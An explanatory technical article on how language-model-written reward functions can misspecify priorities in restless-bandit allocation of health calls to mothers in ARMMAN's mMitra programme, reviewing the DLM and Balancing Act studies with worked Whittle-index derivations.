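# Reward misspecification in LLM-designed rewards: how priorities and weights shape allocation policies

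## What a reward function does in a system that allocates scarce help

A reward function is a rule, usually a few lines of computer code, that gives a number to every situation a system can end up in. A planning program or a learning algorithm then searches for a policy, or way of acting, that earns the highest total over time. When the system allocates something scarce, such as a health worker's time on the phone, the reward function largely determines who gets it, because people whose good outcomes earn more points tend to get more help.

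Specialists used to write these functions by hand. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, proposed having a large language model write them, so that staff could change an allocation by typing a sentence. One of their test requests was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The code has to express "slightly" as a number, which the request doesn't give. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward function rewards and what the people responsible want, and a language model can introduce one even when its code runs without errors.

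### Too many mothers, too few callers

Most of the direct evidence on this subject comes from simulations of one programme, mMitra, run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. It sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of a minute or two, matched to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the child. Roughly 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to keep them listening. In one trial, they could reach 300 of the 3,000 women each week.

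Software has helped choose which mothers to phone since April 2022, and according to Verma and colleagues, more than 350,000 mothers have benefited. That software aimed at overall engagement, without favouring any group. The versions in which a language model rewrites this aim exist only in simulation. Every enrolled woman gets the automated messages and can request a call herself, so the algorithm allocates only the extra calls, not health care itself.

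ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. Everything that follows depends on this measure.

### The restless bandit and the Whittle index

Researchers model the calling problem as a restless bandit, a name that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each of the N mothers is an arm, in either state 1 (engaged) or state 0 (not engaged). Each week the planner chooses an action for every arm, either to call or not to call. The budget K is the maximum number of calls per week, and the horizon T is the number of weeks being planned for. The bandit is restless because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

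The model describes each mother with just four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. Researchers estimate these transition probabilities from past listening records and from what women state at registration, such as age, income and education. The records contain few calls, so the estimates for the two probabilities that involve a call are less reliable.

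The default reward, R(s) = s, gives one point each week for each engaged mother and nothing for the others. The planner allocates its K weekly calls to maximize the expected total reward, usually discounting later weeks a little. Solving this exactly is infeasible for thousands of arms, because a call this week changes which calls will be worth making for months. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the standard workaround, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. In their trial with 23,003 mothers, it cut the loss of engagement by about 30%.

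Whittle's idea is to treat each mother separately and to imagine a subsidy λ that the planner collects in every week in which it leaves her alone. With a tiny subsidy it pays to call her, and with a huge one it does not. Somewhere in between the two choices are worth the same, and that amount is her Whittle index:

W(s) = inf { λ : Q(s, no call; λ) = Q(s, call; λ) }

Here Q is the expected discounted total reward from one mother, including the subsidy, if the planner takes the given action now and acts optimally afterwards. The "inf" means the smallest λ that makes the two sides equal. Each week the planner looks up each mother's index for her current state and calls the K mothers with the highest values.

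A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the index measures. Suppose only next week matters and the discount factor is 0.9. Asha and Binita are both not listening. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 0.2 to 0.6, and Binita's from 0.70 to 0.75. Under the default reward, Asha's index is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36 and Binita's is 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.045. Asha gets the call because it would raise her chance of listening more. A third woman in a far worse position, whose chance was 0.05 with or without a call, would have an index of zero. The full index also counts later weeks, but it still ranks people by how much help would change, so need itself counts only if the reward includes it.

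### One number for each kind of person

Putting it there means letting the reward depend on a mother's features as well as on her state. Write z for her feature profile (her age band, income bracket, education and so on) and R(s, z) for the reward. The code can be as elaborate as its writer likes, with nested conditions, powers and products. With only two states, though, any such function equals

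R(s, z) = R(0, z) + s × [R(1, z) − R(0, z)],

as one can check by putting in s = 0 and s = 1. The term R(0, z) is a flat payment that arrives every week whatever the planner does. It adds the same amount to the total of every policy, so it cannot make one policy better than another, and in the formula for the Whittle index it appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is the bracket, the extra reward a mother earns for being engaged instead of not engaged. This is the effective weight of her profile:

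w(z) = R(1, z) − R(0, z)

Two reward functions that give every profile the same effective weight lead to the same best policy, however different the code looks. The result needs three conditions, all of which hold in the calling model: two states, features that calls do not alter, and a reward that depends on the state and not on the action. (An algorithm that learns by trial and error may still train better or worse with a large flat payment in the reward. The policy it should arrive at stays the same.)

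Reducing code to weights makes it readable. Behari and colleagues print a function that a model wrote in response to a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers. The function adds 4s² for everyone, 10s for the two oldest age groups and 17s for the two youngest. Since s is 0 or 1, s² equals s. The data have five age groups, so the function gives a weight of 4 to women aged 31 to 40, 14 to older women and 21 to younger women.

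The reduction also exposes trouble that the code hides. To illustrate the class of rewards they have in mind, Behari and colleagues write down a function that gives 1 point for a woman aged 20 to 25 in state 0, 10 points for a woman of that age with a high-school education in state 1, and 0 otherwise. Its effective weights are these:

| Profile | R(0) | R(1) | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
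| Aged 20–25, high-school education | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Aged 20–25, any other education | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No coefficient in the function is negative, yet a young woman without a high-school education has a negative weight. A planner that maximised this reward would score higher if she stopped listening. The formula only illustrates notation, and the researchers instructed their language model to write a reward that increases with the state, which would rule this case out if the model complied. Still, a reader who checked only the signs of the coefficients would miss the problem.

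Faults that matter in other kinds of task can be harmless here. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) audited model-written rewards for small grid worlds where an agent must find keys and open doors. It found two recurring faults. One was reward flooding, where bonuses for intermediate steps pile up although the agent never finishes the task. The other was misreading the interface that supplies the code's information. A bonus on every step is dangerous in a grid world because the agent can collect more of it by delaying the end. A calling programme with a fixed number of weeks can't be prolonged, so a flat weekly bonus adds the same total to every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. Misreading the interface would do just as much damage here as in a grid world. In DLM the code refers to features by number, so that "11" means ages 51 to 60, and one wrong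 digit favours a different group of women.

### The loop that produces the reward

DLM, the system of Behari and colleagues, goes from request to policy in a cycle of five steps.

1. Someone writes a request in ordinary language. No other human input is necessary.
2. The language model receives the request, a numbered list of features and some rules of syntax, and writes several candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python.
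3. For each candidate, the system derives a policy that collects as much of that reward as it can.
4. A simulator runs each policy on model mothers and adds up the weeks they spend engaged. It reports the results by group: so many per cent of all engaged weeks went to women aged 51 to 60, so many to the lowest income bracket, and so on.
5. The language model reads these percentages and picks the candidate that seems to fit the request best. The chosen function goes into the prompt for the next round as an example to improve on.

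The language model writes the reward function and judges the simulated outcome, but a conventional optimiser chooses which mothers get help. The model has no score for the right answer, since in practice nobody has one, so it has to infer from the percentages whether a request to favour a group "slightly" had only a slight effect. For the request about the oldest women, one pair of candidate functions gave the 51–60 age group 28.17% and 31.65% of all engaged weeks, and the model (Google's Gemini Pro) chose the function with the higher share. These percentages don't show whether a group's share rose because the group gained or because everyone else lost.

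Step 3 has two versions. Behari and colleagues trained each policy by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error in the simulator, with samples of 48 arms and two rounds of two candidates. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, kept the loop but computed the Whittle index directly, which let them simulate 2,100 arms with 210 calls a week over 12 weeks and produce 20 candidates per request. They cite speed and stability as their reasons. Computing the index also makes misspecification easier to study, because it removes most of the doubt about whether a bad allocation comes from the reward or from failed training. In both versions the simulator uses estimated or partly synthetic transition probabilities, so the accuracy of the percentages in step 4 depends on the accuracy of those probabilities.

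### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the system maximises. They sort the gaps between the two into three kinds, which they illustrate with examples from road traffic.

Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic controller meant to reduce both commuting time and hard acceleration will shorten commutes but use more fuel if its reward hardly penalises acceleration. In the calling programme, a function would be misweighted if it gave the oldest women a hundred times the weight of the others when the request was to favour them slightly.

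A wrong proxy, which the paper calls an "ontological" misspecification, measures the same concept by different means. In one traffic experiment, the proxy was average speed instead of average commuting time. Small neural networks let a self-driving car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones parked it on the slip road because the many cars already on the motorway then did not have to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised commuting time because the parked car never arrived. In ARMMAN's case, the proxy is listening. The messages are meant to make mothers and children healthier, and the reward counts weeks in which a woman hears more than 30 seconds of one message. Messages in the data that Behari and colleagues used lasted 115 seconds on average, so a woman can count as engaged after hearing about a quarter of one. Verma and colleagues, in *Decisions and Deployment*, also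 treat listening as a proxy, and ran a separate study to see whether the calls changed the use of iron and calcium supplements.

A proxy's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto side streets. An allocation system has the same problem if it totals rewards over only 12 weeks. ARMMAN's messages continue through pregnancy and for a year after the birth, but a planner with a 12-week horizon gives no weight to whether a woman drops out in week 13.

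Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards in four simulated settings (traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game) and trained networks of increasing size on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of four misweightings, three of four wrong proxies and the one case of narrow scope. These counts don't establish that misweighting is milder, because nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rate. The true reward also declined when the researchers trained longer on a video-game reward that underweighted smooth movement. The more useful finding for allocation is that harm often appeared even where proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a reward that looks roughly right can still cause harm when a system optimises it hard.

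The kinds of misspecification also differ in who can repair them. Whoever writes the reward code, human or language model, controls only the effective weights. Changing these can correct a misweighting, and it can also correct some wrong proxies, those that stand in for a group of people. For example, one of the DLM test requests asks for impoverished young mothers to be identified by age and education, and the researchers' reference function rewards illiterate teenagers, although it could have used the income brackets on the list of features. But no set of weights can make the reward measure healthy pregnancies instead of 30 seconds of listening, or make it count week 13.

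### Why two groups mean two objectives

The request "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers" names two groups. Some women belong to both, some to one and many to neither. Calls are limited, so every call to a poor young woman is one that a better-off older woman does not get. The planner has a separate objective for each group, which is the number of weeks its members spend engaged, and beyond some point can raise one number only by lowering the other. Verma and colleagues argue in *Balancing Act* that any request of this form is therefore a problem with several objectives, even if its author thinks of it as a single wish.

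Two reasonable translations of the same request can differ widely. Applied to the mothers, one function multiplies the conditions, so a woman has weight 1 if she is both poor and older, and 0 otherwise. The other adds them, so a woman has weight 2 if she meets both conditions, 1 if she meets only one, and 0 if she meets neither. English "and" allows either reading. A poor woman of twenty has weight 0 under the product, the same as a rich woman her age, but under the sum she has weight 1 and competes for calls equally with an older woman with money.

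That equal rate is also a decision. The request didn't specify it, and a function with weights of 3 and 1 would also fit the request. The result affects the women the request leaves out too, because both functions give them zero weight and the planner gains nothing by phoning them. A reward function has to give every profile a number, and those numbers determine how much engagement among older women the planner will give up for a little more among poor women, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

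## Writing a stated priority as a reward function

Most of the functions that language models have written for the calling programme follow one pattern:

R(s, z) = b × s + m × s × C(z)

Here C(z) is a condition on a mother's features that equals 1 if she meets it and 0 otherwise. The base term b rewards engagement in every woman, and the multiplier m adds to that reward for women the request favours, so the effective weight is b outside the favoured group and b + m inside it. Only the ratio of these two weights affects who is called, because multiplying both by the same positive number scales every Whittle index equally and leaves the mothers' ranking unchanged. A function with b = 1 and m = 2 therefore leads to the same calls as one with b = 10 and m = 20.

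Anyone writing a stated priority as a reward function must choose which features to include in the condition, what cutoffs to use for words like "low" or "old", how to combine two conditions, and how much more weight to give the favoured women than the others. A request in ordinary language rarely specifies all of these choices.

### Which features, and where "low" begins

The language model can use only the features listed in its prompt. Behari and colleagues had 43 features for each woman, but they hid the first seven because they considered them sensitive, and they left pregnancy history out of the study. Even with a more capable model, a health worker who wanted to favour women with an earlier difficult pregnancy would have to use a stand-in such as age.

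The features on the list come in bands, so every "low" needs a cut-off. Behari and colleagues wrote a reference function by hand for each of their 16 test requests, and even these contain cut-offs that one could dispute. For mothers with "low education", the reference favours only illiterate women. For "the bottom 12.5%" of incomes, it favours the band from 0 to 5,000. The list has eight income bands, so 12.5% apparently means one band in eight and not one woman in eight. The reference also skips the band below, which the list labels "no income". (That may have affected nobody, since the no-income band accounts for 0% of engaged weeks in every sample that the paper prints.)

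Another request is for "the absolute lowest earners in the population", but the reference function covers everyone with an income of up to 10,000. In the printed samples, these women account for between 51% and 67% of all engaged weeks. If the samples are typical, the function favours about half the programme or more, which is strange for a request about the very poorest.

In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues let the model decide what counts as "low". In one prompt, they told it that the word could mean the lowest band, the lowest three, or something else. For an invented feature with five bands, one of the resulting candidate functions gives a weight of 3 to the lowest band, 2.5 to the next and 2 to everyone else, while another gives 1 to the lowest band and nothing to anyone else. In simulation, people in the second-lowest band had a total utility of 137 under the first function and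 55 under the second. For a request to favour women with "high education", the model chose a function that rewards only the graduate category, so a woman with a postgraduate degree has a weight of zero, the same as a woman who cannot read.

The cut-off also matters when researchers evaluate the result. Verma and colleagues ran DLM on requests that named two groups, then added up the percentage changes in the two groups' utility relative to the default reward. With the same reward functions, the sum was a 6.2% gain when "low" and "high" meant only the single most extreme band, and an 8.7% loss when they meant the three most extreme bands.

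### "And" in English, "or" in code

*Balancing Act* writes the two readings of "and" as the product s(1 − A)B and the sum s(1 − A) + sB. Let A = 0 stand for low income and B = 1 for older age. The table gives the effective weights for all four profiles. Its last column adds a logical "or", which the paper's example does not include.

| Profile | s(1 − A)B | s(1 − A) + sB | s × ((1 − A) or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
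| Low income, older (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low income, younger (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher income, older (A = 1, B = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher income, younger (A = 1, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product suits a request where the difficulty comes from the combination, for instance if older women manage well unless they are also poor. The sum suits a request where poverty and age each add difficulty, so a woman with both needs more help than a woman with one. With the logical "or", a woman who meets both conditions counts no more than a woman who meets one.

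Sometimes the facts rule out one reading of "and". One DLM request favours "both the youngest and oldest", and its reference function uses "or" because no woman belongs to both groups. Another favours women who want calls before 10:30 am and who registered through an NGO, and its reference function uses "and". In an example from outside health care, Verma and colleagues imagine a security officer asking a scheduling system to "prioritize slightly more air marshals on routes to Tokyo and Paris". A flight usually has one destination, so a literal "and" would favour almost no flights.

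To measure how often their model got the logic right, Behari and colleagues took the functions that used at least every feature in the reference and counted how many also combined those features to the same effect. Across the 12 requests with more than one feature, the share ranged from 62% to 90%. On every request, then, the model sometimes found all the right features but combined them differently from the reference.

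### Sixteen requests and a hidden reference

The DLM experiment is the main evidence on how well a language model makes these choices. Behari and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from January 2022 records on 7,668 mothers, whom ARMMAN had followed for seven weeks. One in five had received at least one live call. Gemini Pro wrote the rewards for the 16 requests. The researchers made 200 runs ("seeds") per request, each with its own sample of 48 women.

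To score a policy, the researchers used the reference function for the request, which they call the Base reward. The system never sees it. They simulated the policy, added up the Base reward it earned, and placed the total on a scale between two other policies:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_Base − R_random)

Here R is the total for the policy under test, R_random is the total when the planner calls women at random, and R_Base is the total for a policy trained on the Base reward. Random calling therefore scores 0 and the Base policy scores 1.

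| Policy | Average score over 16 requests |
|---|---|
| No calls at all | −0.06 |
| Random calls | 0 |
| Default reward (all women equal) | 0.57 |
| DLM without reflection | 0.87 in the text, 0.85 in the results table |
| DLM with reflection | 0.93 in the text, 0.92 in the results table |
| Base reward | 1 |

In the last step of the loop, which the paper calls "reflection", the model picks a candidate and tries again. The paper gives two sets of averages for DLM without reconciling them. The scores in the table's 16 rows match the lower set, averaging 0.85 and 0.92. The paper's main chart uses interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, and this may explain the higher set. The difference is too small to change any conclusion.

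With reflection, DLM beat the default reward on all 16 requests and scored 0.90 or more on 11 of them. Reflection improved the score significantly on eight requests and lowered it on four. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.92 on the request for the youngest and oldest women, and from 0.94 to 0.87 on a request about late-morning calls to NGO members. The paper tested only for improvement, but the p-values of 0.999 and 0.985 suggest that these two declines are real. Behari and colleagues call such declines rare and of little practical importance, since the policies still scored close to the Base policy.

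The scale depends on the Base rewards, and the same researchers wrote both the rewards and the requests. A high score means that a policy does well on their reading of the request, and a policy based on another sensible reading can score lower. For example, one request is to favour women "who likely work early in the morning and late at night". Its Base reward favours women who prefer calls between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning or between 12:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon. The researchers may have reasoned that a night worker is free in the afternoon, or someone may have typed the wrong feature number. A model that chose the earliest and latest calling slots would match only one of the two reference features.

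A small sample may also include nobody from the group that the reward is meant to favour. Women aged 51 to 60 are rare in a programme for new mothers. They account for 0% of engaged weeks in two of the three samples that the paper prints, and for about 1% in a larger simulation that Verma and colleagues print, drawn from the same programme. If none of the 48 women in a run is over 50, the Base reward for "the oldest" gives all of them the same weight, and the run cannot show whether the model favours older women.

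All 16 requests were in English, and Behari and colleagues say that Indian languages still need testing. *LLM-based Fine Tuning of Restless Multi-armed Bandits for Public Health* (Subramanian, Krishnan and colleagues) describes a project to test whether such a system treats people fairly when commands are in other languages, including ones with little training data.

### How much is "slightly"?

All 16 requests begin with "While still prioritizing all" and then specify a slight preference. All 16 Base rewards have the form 0.1s + 2s × C(z), so a woman in the favoured group has an effective weight of 2.1 and any other woman 0.1, a ratio of 21 to 1. Few people would call this preference slight, since under such a reward the planner will give up 20 engaged weeks among other women to gain one for a woman in the favoured group.

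The model's own answers vary widely. The table lists functions that the paper prints for three of the requests, with their effective weights.

| Slight preference for | Function | Weight of others | Weight of favoured women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest | Without reflection | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| The oldest | With reflection | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The oldest (appendix) | Candidate passed over | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
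| The oldest (appendix) | Candidate chosen | 0.1 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Candidate passed over | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Candidate chosen | 0.1 | 3.6 | 36 |
| The youngest and the oldest | Without reflection | 4 | 21 and 14 | 5.25 and 3.5 |
| The youngest and the oldest | With reflection | 0.1 | 14.1 and 10.1 | 141 and 101 |

The word "slightly" produced ratios from 1.2 to 141, which shows that the model did not translate it into a consistent number. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each ratio was.

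The scores are no evidence that the model can turn a word of degree, such as "slightly", into a suitable weight. DLM with reflection averaged 0.99 on the request about the oldest women, and the paper's example of such an answer has a ratio of 1.2 to 1. If functions this mild do score close to 1, then a policy trained at 1.2 to 1 does almost as well at 21 to 1 as a policy trained for that ratio. The ratio would then hardly affect the outcome in this simulation, and the score couldn't show whether the model picked a good one. If the ratio does matter, the high average must come mainly from functions with steep ratios, and the model scores well by ignoring the word "slightly".

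The model may also have copied its weights from an example in its prompt. A sample prompt in the paper's appendix includes a worked example for a different request, to emphasise women who are both older and rich. The example answer is 0.1s + 2s × (aged 51 to 60 and in the top income band). Every Base reward uses the same constants, 0.1 and 2, so the prompt contained the Base weights even though it didn't include the Base rewards themselves. Several of the printed candidates repeat both numbers, and others keep the 0.1 and change only the multiplier. A model-written function whose weights resemble the Base reward's could therefore reflect a sound choice of weights or imitation of the example. A fair test would remove or change the numbers in the example and check whether the model's answers change too.

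Behari and colleagues present the choice between the two functions for Marathi speakers as a case where reflection helped to tune the weights. The model picked 36 to 1 over 2 to 1, which they note is closer to the scaling in the Base reward. It is also further from the request, which asked for a slight focus. In the feedback the model received, women aged 31 to 40 accounted for 82.79% of engaged weeks under the steeper function and 81.90% under the milder one, and Marathi speakers accounted for 83.14% and 81.74%. The milder function also left out women aged 41 to 50, who accounted for about 1% of engaged weeks. These differences are too small for a person or a language model to work out which ratio better fits "slightly". The paper proves mathematically that a language model could search for good weights under certain assumptions, but the proof does not show that Gemini Pro did so.

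### High scores with unexpected features

The researchers also compared the features in the model's functions with those in the Base rewards. Precision is the share of the model's features that are also in the Base reward, and recall is the share of the Base reward's features that the model used. Precision was between 0.84 and 0.97 for the four requests about calling times and NGO membership, which more or less name their features. It was about 0.5 for "the oldest", because the model often added age groups below the top one.

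The most puzzling result concerns women "who do not own their own phone". This is one of the plainer requests, and the feature list has separate entries for women who use their husband's phone and women who use a family phone. The Base reward uses both. Yet precision was only 0.07 without reflection and 0.11 with it, and recall was 0.11 and 0.17. The scores were still among the best in the experiment, at 0.87 and 0.97.

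Behari and colleagues suggest an explanation when they discuss another request, which has the same Base reward and asks the model to infer "technical challenges in reaching the phone". Precision was 0.04 without reflection and 0.06 with it, and the scores were 0.79 and 0.92. They think the model may have found substitute features that tend to occur in the same women as the intended ones. For example, if women without a phone of their own are often illiterate, a function that favours illiterate women will reach many of them.

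The list has a third entry, for women who own their phone, and in the printed samples the three groups make up 100% of engaged weeks. So a function written for the plainer request could simply favour everyone for whom "the woman owns the phone" is false. It would select exactly the same women as the Base reward and should score 1, but its precision and recall would both be 0 because it uses none of the same features. The paper doesn't print any answers to this request, so readers can't tell how often the model wrote such a function.

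Matching features can mislead in this way, as one printed answer to the request about technical challenges shows. Its reward function favours women who use their husband's phone and who registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a primary health centre. In the printed samples, every engaged week belongs to a woman from one of these three channels, so the second condition appears to exclude nobody. That condition adds three features that the Base reward doesn't use and lowers precision without changing any calls. The function's real fault is leaving out women who use a family phone.

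If the model did use substitutes, a programme would want to know which members of the favoured group got help, but the score only gives the group's total engagement. A literate woman who shares her husband's phone may get no calls because the function favours illiterate women, while an illiterate woman with her own phone gets several. The score also does not show whether the substitute would work elsewhere, such as in a district where most illiterate women own phones. Even within the experiment, some of the correlations may be accidental, because each run uses a fixed sample of only 48 women, with 36 visible features each.

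The scale is also more lenient than it looks. A policy trained on the default reward, which does not account for phone ownership, scores 0.50 on the request about phone ownership. Scores below 0.50 therefore give little indication of whether a reward function reflects the request.

Two candidates from the appendix, both written for the request about technical challenges, show how little the simulated results can reveal about a function. The first favours women aged 31 to 50 who don't own their phone. The second favours young women above all, with smaller additions for Gujarati speakers and for women who use a family phone. Among women who don't speak Gujarati, the first function gives a woman of 25 with her own phone a weight of 0.1 and a woman of 35 who depends on her husband's phone a weight of 2.1. The second gives them 5 and 1, which reverses the order. Yet women without their own phone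 accounted for 65.3% of engaged weeks under the first function and 66.2% under the second. The model chose the second. Behari and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't the choice one would want, which a health worker would have seen from the weights but not from the percentages. They say that ambiguous requests like this may need more input from people.

### Code that runs and still fails

The appendix of *Balancing Act* prints two functions with simpler faults. The first is a candidate for the request to favour women with high education. It consists of seven features, one for each level of education from illiterate to postgraduate, with a minus sign in front of each. Every woman has exactly one level of education and the function does not include the engagement state s, so it gives every woman −1 whether or not she is engaged. The effective weight and the Whittle index are therefore zero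 for everyone, and the calls depend on how the program breaks ties.

The prompt had told the model to write a reward that is always positive and increases with the state, but this function meets neither requirement. It still ran, and the simulator produced a full set of results, including a utility of 21.13 for graduates. Graduates reached 29.36 under the rival candidate, which did reward them, and the model chose that candidate this time. A program could have rejected the faulty candidate before any simulation by computing R(1, z) − R(0, z) for every profile and checking whether any result was above zero.

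The second fault appears in an answer to "Focus on the young mothers by age". The model's function is s multiplied by feature 7. In the list given with the prompt, feature 7 is for women who completed between six and nine years of school, and feature 0 is for the youngest age group. In the older list that Behari and colleagues used for DLM, feature 7 is for the youngest age group, ages 10 to 20.

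This may just be a printing error. The prompt describes an array of 43 features, which matches the older list, but the new list has only 19 entries, so the figure may show the new list beside an answer to the old one. The same appendix has other errors. One prompt about an invented "feature A" ends with a request for high education, and one candidate has results printed below it even though its extra bracket would cause a syntax error in Python.

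If the model did give this answer to the list as printed, the planner would give weight only to women with six to nine years of school, whatever their age. Python would raise no error, because it only checks that the number falls within the list, and both lists have a feature number 7. If the code used names, such as "age_10_to_20", a health worker could spot the mistake by reading the line.

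## Working out what a weight does to the allocation

In the functions that Behari and colleagues print, the word "slightly" became weight ratios between 1.2 and 141. Whether such a ratio is too high depends on what it does to the calls, which a little algebra can show when the planner uses Whittle indices. Raising a group's weight often changes nothing until it reaches a certain ratio, and then moves many calls at once, so a group doesn't get calls in proportion to its weight.

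### From the weight to the index

The Whittle index is the subsidy at which calling a mother and leaving her alone are worth the same. Take a mother who earns 1 point for each engaged week, and call her index W(s). Now multiply her reward by a positive number w and multiply the subsidy by w too. Every payment in her problem is then w times as large, so every policy earns w times as much and the best policy stays the same. With the weight written as a subscript, this means that for both actions a

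Q_w(s, a; wλ) = w × Q_1(s, a; λ)

If the two actions used to tie at a subsidy of λ, they now tie at wλ. Her index has become w × W(s). (The argument fails for a negative weight, because multiplying by a negative number turns the best policy into the worst.)

A flat weekly payment cancels out of the index, so w can stand for her effective weight in any reward function.

Now suppose favoured women have r times the weight of the others. The planner calls a favoured woman i ahead of another woman j if

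r × W_i > W_j, which means r > W_j / W_i

Here W_i and W_j are the two women's indices under the default reward. Each such pair has its own threshold, and the planner's choice between the two women changes only when r crosses it. Two women in the same group keep the order they had under the default reward, because the same weight multiplies both indices.

The next step is to find what the thresholds depend on. A short formula exists for the case where a call raises a mother's chance of being engaged next week by the same amount d, whether or not she is engaged now. The derivation here starts from the definition of the index and doesn't rely on a published formula. Let g be the discount factor, and let p1 and p0 be her chances of being engaged next week without a call, from state 1 and from state 0. Let V(s) be the value of the best policy from state s, and let D = V(1) − V(0) be the value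 of having her engaged now. The two actions are then worth

Q(s, no call) = w × s + λ + g × [V(0) + p_s × D]

Q(s, call) = w × s + g × [V(0) + (p_s + d) × D]

Calling is better if g × d × D is greater than λ. The index is therefore g × d × D, and it is the same in both states. To find D, note that the better action contributes the same extra amount to V(1) as to V(0), namely the larger of λ and g × d × D. That amount cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

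D = w + g × (p1 − p0) × D, so D = w / (1 − g(p1 − p0))

Putting this into g × d × D gives the index:

W = w·g·d / (1 − g(p1 − p0))

One can check the result by following the effect of a single call. It raises the chance of engagement next week by d. Some of this carries over, because an engaged mother is more likely to be engaged the week after, so the gain is d(p1 − p0) in the second week, d(p1 − p0)² in the third, and so on. Discounted and weighted, the gains add up to

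w × [g·d + g²·d·(p1 − p0) + g³·d·(p1 − p0)² + …]

This geometric series sums to the formula above. If p1 equals p0, nothing carries over and the index is w·g·d. With a weight of 1, this is the one-week calculation that gave Asha an index of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

### A jump at four to one

This example has 200 arms, 100 of them favoured, and a budget of 20 calls a week, or one call for every ten arms, as in the *Balancing Act* simulations. For every arm, g = 0.9 and p1 − p0 = 0.4. A call raises the chance of engagement by 0.05 in the favoured group and by 0.20 in the rest. The numbers are invented, but a gap like this could arise if the favoured women miss messages because they share a phone, which a reminder does little to change.

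Under the default reward, a favoured arm has an index of 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.64 = 0.070, and any other arm has an index of 0.9 × 0.20 / 0.64 = 0.281. The second index is four times the first, so the threshold is a ratio of 4 for every pair of arms from different groups.

| Weight ratio | Index, favoured | Index, rest | Calls to favoured | Calls to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.281 | 0 | 20 |
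| 3 | 0.211 | 0.281 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.281 | 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 1.477 | 0.281 | 20 | 0 |

A weight ratio of 3 to 1 has no effect. At 4 to 1 the groups tie, and the split depends on how the program breaks ties. Ratios of 5 to 1 and 21 to 1 lead to identical calls, so someone who thought 21 was excessive and cut it to 5 would not change the allocation.

Crossing the threshold removes three quarters of the engagement that the calls add. One week's calls produce 20 × 0.20 = 4 more engaged arms the following week if they go to the rest, but only 20 × 0.05 = 1 if they go to the favoured group. Counting all later weeks without discounting, these gains become 4 / (1 − 0.4) = 6.7 and 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.7 engaged weeks. Over 12 weekly rounds, with engagement counted in the week after each round, calls to the rest add 75.6 engaged weeks and calls to the favoured group add 18.9. Raising the weight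 ratio from 3:1 to 5:1 therefore gives the favoured group 18.9 engaged weeks and takes 75.6 from the others. Verma and colleagues warn in *Balancing Act* that total engagement can drop severely when a request favours people who don't benefit much from help.

The weight ratio sets the maximum number of engaged weeks the planner will give up elsewhere to gain one in the favoured group. The number it actually gives up depends on the population. In this example it is always 4, so a planner with a limit of 3 makes no trades, and a planner with a limit of 21 makes all of them but still gives up 4 weeks for each week gained.

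One thing does hold for any population, provided the planner finds the best policy for each reward: a higher ratio never reduces the favoured group's engagement. Let F be the group's discounted engaged weeks and O everyone else's. Policy A is the best for ratio r and policy B is the best for a higher ratio r′. Then

r·F_A + O_A ≥ r·F_B + O_B

r′·F_B + O_B ≥ r′·F_A + O_A

Adding these and cancelling gives (r′ − r)(F_B − F_A) ≥ 0, so F_B is at least as large as F_A. A higher weight therefore can't make the favoured group worse off, though it may not help.

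### When mothers differ within a group

The jump is so sharp because all the arms in a group respond identically. Suppose instead that the effect of a call varies evenly from 0 to 0.10 across the favoured group and from 0 to 0.40 across the rest. The averages are still 0.05 and 0.20. The planner now calls everyone whose weighted effect is above a cut-off c, which depends on the budget. There are 100 − 1000c/r favoured arms above the cut-off and 100 − 250c others. Setting the total to 20 gives 100 − 720/(4 + r) calls to the favoured group, for ratios r between 3.2 and 5. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation with 50 calls.

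| Weight ratio | Calls to favoured: same effect within each group, 20 calls | Effects vary, 20 calls | Effects vary, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | tie | 10 | 25 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 15 | 29 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 21 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

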